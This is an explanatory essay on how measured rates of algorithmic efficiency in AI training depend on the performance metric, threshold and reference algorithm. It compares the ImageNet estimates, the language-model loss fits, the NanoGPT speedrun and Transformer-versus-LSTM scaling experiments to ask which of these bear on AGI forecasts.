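# How measures of algorithmic efficiency in AI depend on the definition of performance, and which benchmarks bear on AGI

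## What a claim of algorithmic efficiency says

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning concerns how much computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. A model's training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better chips make each operation cheaper, while better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. A claim of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate of that reduction, usually given as a yearly rate. One widely quoted rate, a threefold reduction each year, comes from a 2024 estimate for language models by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

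OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) compares compute to money. Economists adjust dollars for inflation, and compute needs a similar adjustment, but in the opposite direction, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

### The basic measurement

To compare two algorithms, a researcher first fixes a performance threshold, say 80% of the answers right on some test. She trains a model with the older algorithm until it reaches the threshold, counts the operations, and does the same with the newer algorithm. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

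compute-equivalent gain = old compute ÷ new compute, at equal performance

If the older algorithm takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a given performance and the newer one takes 3 × 10²³, the gain is 3. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) uses this ratio to compare improvements that otherwise share no unit, such as a new prompting method and fine-tuning a model to use a web browser. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) expresses the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old one on C operations. This notation allows the gain to vary with the amount of compute, which a single ratio cannot show.

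If the dates of the two algorithms are known, the gain can be expressed as a rate. If the gain over one year is g, the compute needed to reach the threshold halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months. For g = 3, that is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 7.6 months. "Threefold a year" and "halving every 7.6 months" are the same claim, and both imply gains of 9× over two years and 27× over three if the rate holds. A halving time of 16 months equals a gain of 1.7× a year, and one of 9 months equals 2.5×.

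One can also ask the reverse question, how much more compute the old algorithm would have needed to match the new one. Ho and Arden Berg took this approach in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They asked how much more initial training OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to equal o1, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. The two questions have the same answer only if the gain is the same at every scale, which means that the lines for the two algorithms are parallel on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. Ho conceded in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that this picture is too simple.

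Researchers who accept the simplification can multiply a model's training compute by its gain over a reference algorithm to get its effective compute. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a gain of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is how much the reference algorithm would have needed to do as well.

The same gain can also be expressed as the capability it adds at a fixed compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that a better algorithm raises the whole line. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points on some capability scale, and a new algorithm adds 5 points with no extra compute. Five points are half of what a tenfold increase in compute adds, so the efficiency gain is the square root of ten, about 3.2×.

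### AlexNet, and the choices behind a factor of 44

Early measurements of algorithmic efficiency in neural networks used images. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose AlexNet as the older algorithm, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. The task was to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The threshold was the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They then retrained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy.

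By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations. Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time of efficiency at 16 months (the formula above, with seven full years, gives 15.4). Moore's law, the rule of thumb for hardware progress, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

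Anyone who claims a gain in algorithmic efficiency has to choose a measure of performance, a threshold on that measure, a resource to count, an older algorithm to compare with, and a rule for which improvements qualify as algorithmic. Hernandez and Brown published enough detail to show how several of these choices affected their result.

The threshold mattered less than they had feared. At the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, they found that efficiency had improved 10×, doubling every 17 months.

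The reference model, AlexNet, mattered more. Its 2012 training run made 90 passes through the data but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The last 0.3 points of accuracy therefore account for almost a third of the 44× figure. Tuning the newer models also had a large effect. Initially, many of them crossed the threshold at exactly the 31st pass, when the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tenfold. Smoothing that schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

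The 44× figure counts only the compute for the final training run. It excludes the compute for the automated search over possible designs, which accounts for much of EfficientNet's performance. The trend in dollars is also very different. Entrants in a public contest cut the price of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, but that drop reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware as well as better algorithms.

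What counts as algorithmic is partly a matter of convention. Hernandez and Brown found a 2.1× gain just from shrinking a ResNet to a size that suits AlexNet's modest accuracy, which some readers would hesitate to call a discovery. When OpenAI announced that it would track such records, its rules for the vision task allowed no training data besides ImageNet, so better data could not contribute. Usage has since widened, and Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Gundlach and colleagues use a definition between these two. It includes the network's design, the training recipe and the split of a budget between model size and amount of data, but they ran no experiments on data quality.

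### Other tasks, other rates

Hernandez and Brown also worked out gains for machine translation, the board game Go, and the video game Dota 2. In each row below, the newer system performs at least as well as the older one.

| Task | Older → newer system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | AlexNet → EfficientNet | 44× | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Images | ResNet → EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
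| Translation | Seq2Seq → Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT → Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero → AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five → OpenAI Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

Algorithmic efficiency improved by 1.7× a year on images and by about 4× a year on translation. The rate for translation also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) improved efficiency by about 4× a year over a predecessor from three years earlier, and by 9× over one from the year before.

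The gains on the two games call for more caution. Hernandez and Brown warned that these gains cover short periods and came mostly from single research groups improving their own systems, so they reflect different conditions from progress across a whole field. Extrapolating them to a year also doesn't give a reliable forecast. A fivefold gain in two months compounds to more than 15,000× over a year, but Hernandez and Brown's companion announcement puts the gap between the two Dota systems at three months, which gives 625×.

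All the tasks had also attracted heavy investment, and people agreed that AI had improved at them a great deal. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates of efficiency gain on similar tasks. They left open whether tasks outside that group, including certain kinds of reasoning, would show more than small gains.

### The same task by another method

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied ImageNet again without retraining any models. They fitted a statistical model to a dataset of 124 published vision models that listed each one's accuracy, year, number of training images and estimated compute. Their reason was that some methods show their advantages only at the scale they were designed for, so retraining them to reach an old, easy target may miss the benefit.

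In their model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped terms, one for effective compute and one for effective data. The compute term looks like this:

effective compute (in logarithms) = constant + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

The result depends on the ratio of the two coefficients. One more year of research adds 0.159, and multiplying the compute by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) adds 0.154, so a year of better algorithms improved accuracy about as much as 2.8 times the compute. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data to see how far chance could move it, they got an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. This corresponds to a central value of 2.5× per year, with a range from 1.4× to about 10×.

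They offered two explanations for why progress looked faster than in the earlier work, and neither is fully convincing. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold, which old designs soon reach with more compute alone, so better algorithms get too little credit. But their own figures show a halving time of 7.7 months at an accuracy of 60% (counting only the model's first guess), slightly below AlexNet's level of about 63%, and 6.7 months at 80%. The halving time falls sharply only at 88%, close to the best models of the time, where it is 0.67 months. Near AlexNet's level, the fit already gives about half of Hernandez and Brown's halving time, and the choice of threshold cannot explain that difference.

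Their other explanation is that old designs rerun today benefit from modern software libraries, which narrows the measured gap. This would matter a good deal for hours of training, but it should barely affect a count of operations unless researchers infer the count from hours on a chip. Erdil and Besiroglu used that as one of their two methods for estimating compute.

The remaining gap comes from the difference in method, plus noise. Hernandez and Brown trained selected networks until they reached a fixed level of performance, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a smooth surface to published results. The earlier estimate of sixteen months lies well inside the later interval, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Taken at face value, though, the central estimates rise from 1.7× to 2.5× a year on the same images when the estimator changes.

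### Catching up and moving the frontier

The 44× figure measures how much less compute later designs needed to match the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. It reflects the catch-up rate, the speed at which the compute needed for an already reached capability falls. This rate suits questions about how soon smaller developers can afford the capabilities the largest ones have now.

The frontier rate is the speed at which better algorithms and data raise the best capability that a given amount of compute can reach. Measuring it requires the old algorithm to match the new model, rather than the reverse. Hernandez and Brown estimated such a figure, which they called more speculative than the rest of their paper. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and the AlexNet trend was 25×, so they multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5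 million-fold. They were comparing against a 2012 model scaled up with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that".

Nobody trained that model. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but gave up because no one can observe it. They noted that one could approximate the experiment, at great expense, by asking clever physicists and mathematicians who had never seen modern methods to work on the problems without access to modern results. The same difficulty applies to newer models. As Ho pointed out for Epoch AI, records of past releases do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Researchers usually use a scaling law instead. They train a family of smaller models with the old method, fit a curve of performance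 against compute, and extend the curve. The answer then depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the largest model they trained.

A catch-up rate is also a poor estimate of the rate of progress at the frontier, because it can be either too high or too low. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it requires the stronger model to exist already and does little for whoever is in front. The algorithms that first produce a capability may also save a huge amount of compute that no catch-up measurement records. Hernandez and Brown guessed that simply scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more. For this reason, they thought 44× might strongly understate progress in image classification.

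People who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do most of the intellectual work humans do, want the frontier rate. They often express the remaining distance to AGI as an amount of effective compute, and growing budgets supply only part of that amount. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same unit for a related question, how much progress would follow in the first year after AI systems fully automate research inside an AI company.

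A toy calculation shows how the assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects a forecast. Suppose training compute grows 4.1× a year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, and some capability requires a thousand times today's effective compute. The wait is 3.6 years if algorithms improve at Hernandez and Brown's 1.7× a year, and 3.0 years at Erdil and Besiroglu's 2.5×. The ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval give 1.8 and 4.0 years. All of these calculations use a catch-up rate for image recognition, but the forecast needs a frontier rate for general capability.

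## Prediction loss as the measure of performance

The threefold-a-year figure for language models measures performance by prediction loss. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, a researcher runs the model on text it did not see in training, takes the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually followed, averages the results and flips the sign. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss instead, called perplexity. A loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 27, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

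Loss has some practical advantages for comparing models built a decade apart. A network from 2012 would probably do no better than guessing on a modern exam, so it would set no meaningful score for newer models to match, but its loss can be measured on any text. Loss is also continuous, so a slightly better model gets a slightly lower loss even if it answers no more exam questions correctly. And because loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as models and datasets grow, researchers can interpolate to compare models that never reached exactly the same loss.

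### Fitting a rate to the models of 2012–2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2 and WikiText-103) and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text, because people had tested models on them throughout the period. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had all the data the analysis required, namely perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. Models from one paper tend to share algorithms, so they kept at most three from each, which removed about 50 more.

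They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite dataset. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

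Ho and colleagues then added time. They assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token count for more, at a constant exponential rate:

L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−u(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−v(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The new constants, u and v, determine how fast the two terms shrink each year when N and D stay the same.

Shrinking the last term by a factor of e^v has the same effect as multiplying the data by e^(v ÷ β), so the data needed for a given loss halves every (β ÷ v) × ln 2 years. Likewise, the number of parameters needed halves every (α ÷ u) × ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply. If the data requirement halved every 12 months and the parameter requirement every 24 months, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months.

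Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted it. Their preferred variant gives each text collection its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates for all of them. It also sets E to zero, because they could not estimate E precisely from their data and including it made little difference to the halving times. The results changed between the March 2024 version and the one they published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The last column converts their halving times into yearly gains.

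| Version | Equations used | Halving time | Interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| March 2024 | Ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months | 2.9× (1.6–256×) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months | 3.9× (2.1–12×) |
| NeurIPS | Range of variants | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months | 3.0× (1.4–130×) |

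The March version gives 95% intervals. The interval in the third row is 90%, and the conference paper labels the last one 95% in its main text and 90% in its abstract. Both abstracts summarise the result as a halving about every 8 months. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the very fast end of these ranges, and a 130-fold yearly gain is not believable, but the slow end is harder to dismiss. They also cautioned that their rate compounds to about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, although no comparison in their data shows a gain that large.

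An appendix to the conference paper has a much simpler check that avoids the scaling law. Ho and colleagues measured how training compute fell over time among models with nearly the same perplexity. At Megatron-LM's perplexity, compute halved every 11.7 months, and at that of another model, ALiBi, every 16.6 months. These are gains of only 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Each trend uses only a handful of models, and Ho and colleagues don't rely on this method.

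*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (Ho, 2024) describes the trade-off in fitting a scaling law. The fit in effect averages over many performance thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them, but the method needs a lot of data and assumes an equation that is unlikely to be exactly true. Equations in which α and β change over time predicted the loss of held-out models almost as well as the preferred one. If one of those equations is right, no single rate of algorithmic progress holds at every scale.

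### Whitfill's objection

The fitted equation implies that everyone who publishes a model in the same year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) finds this hard to believe and works out what happens if it is false in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

Suppose labs with better algorithms also train on more data. Both the algorithms and the extra data lower their models' loss, but only the amount of data appears in the dataset. Data therefore looks more effective than it is, and the estimate of β is too high. Since the yearly improvement in data efficiency is v ÷ β, the estimated rate of progress is too low. If labs with better algorithms use less data, the estimated rate is too high. The same argument applies to parameters.

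It's hard to say which of these is closer to the truth. The labs with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a lab that can already lead the market with good algorithms and a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a bigger one.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the error could be. He took the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, generated artificial losses in which data efficiency improved by 45% a year, and fitted the equation a thousand times for each assumed correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size. The estimated improvement was 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact estimates seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

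Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect that the published rate is too high. Experiments that train many models with the same algorithm give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Using 0.37 in v ÷ β makes the rate about nine times smaller. If the whole threefold rate were overstated by that much, the true gain would be 1.13× a year, with compute requirements halving every 5.7 years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. That may explain the low exponent, but the objection remains, because labs would still choose their dataset sizes with some knowledge of how good their algorithms are.

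Ho and Whitfill disagree less here than one might expect. Ho and colleagues had already listed as a limitation that better algorithms and larger models arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions in this area are shakier than most people realise. Whitfill's preferred remedy is to assign compute or algorithms at random.

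### The NanoGPT speedrun

Nobody has run that experiment at scale, but a public competition comes close. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The target is the loss that Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original NanoGPT code, reached in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

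Contestants may change almost anything except the streams of training and test tokens. Because results vary from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss meets the target. Everyone has the same chips, data and target, which mostly removes the problem Whitfill raised of labs choosing their own compute.

| Date | Record | Change that set it |
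|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, newer position encoding |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new rule for updating the weights |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 min | Several newer network design choices |
| November 2024 | 5.0 min | FlexAttention, a software tool for faster attention |
| January 2025 | 3.0 min | Merged weights, new attention pattern, other changes |
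| March 2026 | 1.43 min | The 77th record |

By May 2026 the record was about 81.8 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). The Yale student who wrote it submitted a run of 81.2 seconds with two classmates. In a June post, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

The Yale submission shows how contestants turn lower loss into saved time. On the students' own machine, the existing code took 1,440 training steps and 80.4 seconds to reach a loss of 3.2794. Cutting the run to 1,410 steps saved 1.6 seconds but raised the loss to 3.2832, just above the limit. The students then changed the attention layers, where the network combines information from different tokens, so that each layer could learn to remove information the network already had. This lowered the loss enough to make up for the 30 missing steps.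 The extra calculation took up part of the time saved, and the run finished in 79.8 seconds.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, sorted the first 77 records by type with help from an AI system. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new library or adapting a known method, account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for about 1.5. Imported ideas sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and invented ideas by 1.6. Developers later used Muon, one of the invented ideas, in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

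A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is 6.5× a year, double the rate Ho and colleagues found, but most of the first 20 records came from applying existing research. Between January 2025 and March 2026, when original ideas were more common, the record improved at about 1.9× a year. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, treats the whole speedup as progress since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and gets 1.6× a year. His starting date seems more sensible for estimating progress in the field, since Karpathy's baseline was meant to reproduce a 2019 model.

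### Operations or minutes

The speedrun measures time, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate refers to the number of operations (FLOP). Contestants can save time without reducing operations, for example by keeping the chips busier or using less precise arithmetic. Gundlach had AI systems estimate the training FLOP behind each record. By those estimates, time savings that did not come from reducing FLOP amounted to only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026.

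A rough check on the early records supports him. By early 2025, contestants had cut training time 15-fold and training tokens 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. The model stayed about the same size, so training FLOP should have fallen roughly in line with the tokens. Dividing 15 by 13.7 also gives about 1.1 for the part of the speedup that didn't come from using fewer FLOP.

The choice makes more difference over a longer period. METR compares two estimates of the progress since 2019. Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707× on fixed hardware, including gains from faster arithmetic and better attention software, while Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75×. Over seven years, these average 2.6× and 1.9× a year, but both put the gain in FLOP efficiency at only 1.6× to 1.7× a year. Gundlach suggests that Karpathy's 2024 baseline already contained most of the software improvements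 that save time without saving operations, which would explain why so few appeared during the speedrun.

The speedrun gives a rate of 1.6× a year, well below threefold but well above the 1.13× that Whitfill's factor of nine would imply. Gundlach estimates that counting better data and better use of it would raise the figure to about 2.2×. The speedrun also has biases in different directions. Contestants tune heavily for one small model and one target, and Jordan concedes that some of their tricks probably won't work at larger scales. Very short runs also penalise methods whose benefits take time to appear. djdumpling tried several newer rules for updating the weights and found that they needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and the run ends before then. METR (2026) has since used the speedrun to test how well AI agents can improve training code.

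### From loss to ability

A falling loss matters for AGI only if models with lower loss can also do more. There is some direct evidence of this for small models trained only to predict text. Jordan scaled up the speedrun code of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested the result on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. It matched the largest GPT-2 for $233, while Karpathy's version cost 2.5 times as much ($576). On the small model, the records set that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the baseline. Much of the gain therefore remained when the model was twelve times larger and was judged by a task score instead of loss, at least in this one run.

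Karpathy's later project, nanochat, tests the same link on more tasks. Its leaderboard, documented on Mintlify, lists loss, but a run counts only if it beats GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. In January 2026, in a note reposted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported that he could do this for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold, or 2.5× a year. Many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun, but some of the reduction is due to cheaper hardware. If Gundlach's estimate of a tenfold fall in the price of computation is right, the remaining reduction is about 60-fold, or 1.8× a year. This is close to the speedrun's rate, even though nanochat measures performance on a set of tasks.

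GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards, however, and some of these tests are close to text prediction, especially HellaSwag, which involves continuing a passage. Even on HellaSwag, the relation between score and loss depends on the model's training data. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original's HellaSwag score after fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, whereas the original may have needed about 100 billion tokens of OpenAI's own data. Gundlach points out that FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag more closely. If so, two models could have equal loss on Wikipedia and quite different HellaSwag scores.

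Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with hard problems. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a reasoning question, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90% but predicts everything else as before. Its loss falls by ln(90) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.0045. In the Yale students' runs, 30 extra training steps lowered the loss by 0.0038. Measured by loss, the large improvement on reasoning questions would therefore be equivalent to about 36 more steps, or 2.5% more training.

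The measured efficiency gain also depends on the length of the test passages. Ho and colleagues estimated that the switch to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), but they did not control for how much preceding text each model could use. Transformers may be better than older networks at using long passages, so a test with more than a thousand tokens of context might show a larger gain. A better ability to use long documents would barely affect the loss on short passages.

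The clearest cases of equal loss but unequal ability come from using a single model in different ways. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This does not change the weights, so the model's loss on Wikipedia stays the same, but its scores in mathematics and programming can rise considerably. Adding a search procedure that tries several answers has the same effect. Ho and colleagues left out such methods, along with improvements in fine-tuning, because they wanted to measure progress only in the initial training.

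Training a model to follow instructions or to reason does change its weights, but the aim is no longer to predict text. Developers reward the model for a helpful reply or a correct final answer, and its loss on Wikipedia may rise as its replies or answers improve. Loss is even less able to measure tool use, because the model never runs a program or looks anything up during the test. The researcher supplies every next token and only checks the probability the model assigned to it.

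## How the threshold and the reference algorithm change the rate

The speedrun's 1.6× a year and Ho and colleagues' 3× a year were measured on training runs of different sizes and from different starting algorithms. Karpathy's baseline was already a Transformer, and training it took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Ho and colleagues' data began in 2012, five years before the Transformer, and included much larger models. Both differences affect the measured rate if newer algorithms save more compute at larger scales.

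### When a single multiplier is enough

A method's reducible loss is the part of its loss that more parameters and data could still remove. It usually falls as a power of training compute:

reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each method. The formula plots as a straight line with steepness α on logarithmic axes. If two methods have the same α, their lines are parallel and the compute-equivalent gain is (A_old ÷ A_new)^(1/α) at every threshold. A researcher can then measure the gain on small, cheap models and apply it to the largest ones.

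If the exponents differ, the lines cross, and the gain is different at each threshold. A single multiplier can't describe the gain, so we need a function f(C), the gain when the old method uses an amount C of compute.

Suppose reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05) for the old method and C^(−0.06) for the new one, with C counted in multiples of the compute at which the two curves cross. To match the old method, the new one needs an amount of compute C′ for which C′^(−0.06) = C^(−0.05), so C′ = C^(5/6). The gain is therefore

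f(C) = C ÷ C^(5/6) = C^(1/6)

| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.32× |
| 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3.2× |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10× |

The new method is worse below the crossing point, and a researcher who could only do runs of that size might well discard it. Above that point, the gain grows with compute. If the old method's compute rises 4.1× a year, f(C) rises by a factor of 4.1^(1/6), or about 1.27, each year, even if no newer method is invented.

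In practice, developers scale up the new method rather than the old one. If they train the new method with a million times the crossing compute, the old one would need about 16 million times the crossing compute to match it, a gain of 16×. In terms of the new method's compute, the gain is C^(1/5), which grows 1.33× a year. For the same budget, the gain is 10× if the old method uses it and 16× if the new method does.

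Effective compute also becomes harder to interpret. In this example it grows 5.4× a year, which a forecaster might split into 4.1× from bigger budgets and 1.33× from better algorithms. Both would stop together if budgets stopped growing, but the split might lead her to expect the 1.33× to continue.

In an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues consider what would follow if better algorithms changed the slope of the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute, instead of raising the line. The capability gained at a fixed compute budget would then depend on the size of the budget. Testing this would require measuring capability gains at fixed budgets of very different sizes, which they left for future work.

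### Small gains in small experiments

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions add up to the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate. They started with ablations, swapping one modern component for its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a threshold loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a threshold of 5.3, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, which a good Transformer reaches with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP.

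Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) improved efficiency by 1.17×, and a newer way of encoding each token's position improved it by 1.44×. Changing the learning-rate schedule improved it by less than 5%. The largest gain within the Transformer's design, 1.87×, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers passing through the network.

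The gains also didn't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together, multiplying the separate losses predicted a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33×. They also compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7× improvement, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Their explanation is that old parts may work badly in a modern model, so swapping them in one at a time exaggerates how much each improvement contributed.

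The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across many model sizes. A footnote gives 2.7× and 5.9× based on individual training curves instead. Those figures bring the four changes much closer to the prediction, so I would put less weight on the exact shortfall than on how small all these numbers are. Even including estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), the total is about 76×. The 22,000× to be explained is about 290 times larger.

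A separate experiment also found modest gains from model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks and found that changes in training recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025) improved efficiency by 3.7× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, not counting improvements in the data. Patel and Han suspect that runs of this size miss many of the gains, because much of the research on model design went into preventing large training runs from breaking down. Where the old method breaks down or plateaus, no amount of compute would let it match the new one, so f(C) is undefined.

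### The same two algorithms at a stricter threshold

Gundlach and colleagues next trained whole families of models, with Transformers of up to about 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to each family:

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 (equivalent to the total loss of 5.3 used in the ablations) and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. Only the threshold differs between the two comparisons. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the first gain is 1.2× a year and the second is 1.4×.

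The 29× figure probably depends more on the fitted curve than on trained networks. Reaching a reducible loss of 2.5 takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP according to the LSTM equation, but the study's largest LSTM would have used about 10¹⁷ FLOP if trained on 40 tokens per parameter.

The other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, while the Chinchilla scaling law gives about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla equation as true and calculated, without training models, how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. Their formula gives an efficiency gain from switching to the Chinchilla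 rule of 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. If Kaplan's rule is the reference, measured algorithmic efficiency therefore rises as developers train larger models, even if they don't change their algorithms.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they use for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360×.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of total, in logarithms |
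|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply, so their shares of the total add up only if they are calculated from logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

These figures come from the revised paper. The first version gave 6,930× for the same period, which is 2.23× a year instead of 2.1×, and 6.28× instead of 7.9× for the LSTM comparison in the ablations. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract in the ICML conference listing still gives the old total. A summary of the first version by their group, MIT FutureTech, extends the curves to a 2025 budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where the scale-dependent share is 91%.

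The revised paper understates the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' 22,000× when it puts it at 6.5×. It treats 22,000× as the gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, but a rate of 2.83× a year would compound to about 93,000× over that time, which would make the gap nearly 28×. Comparing the yearly rates, 2.1× and 2.83×, avoids this problem.

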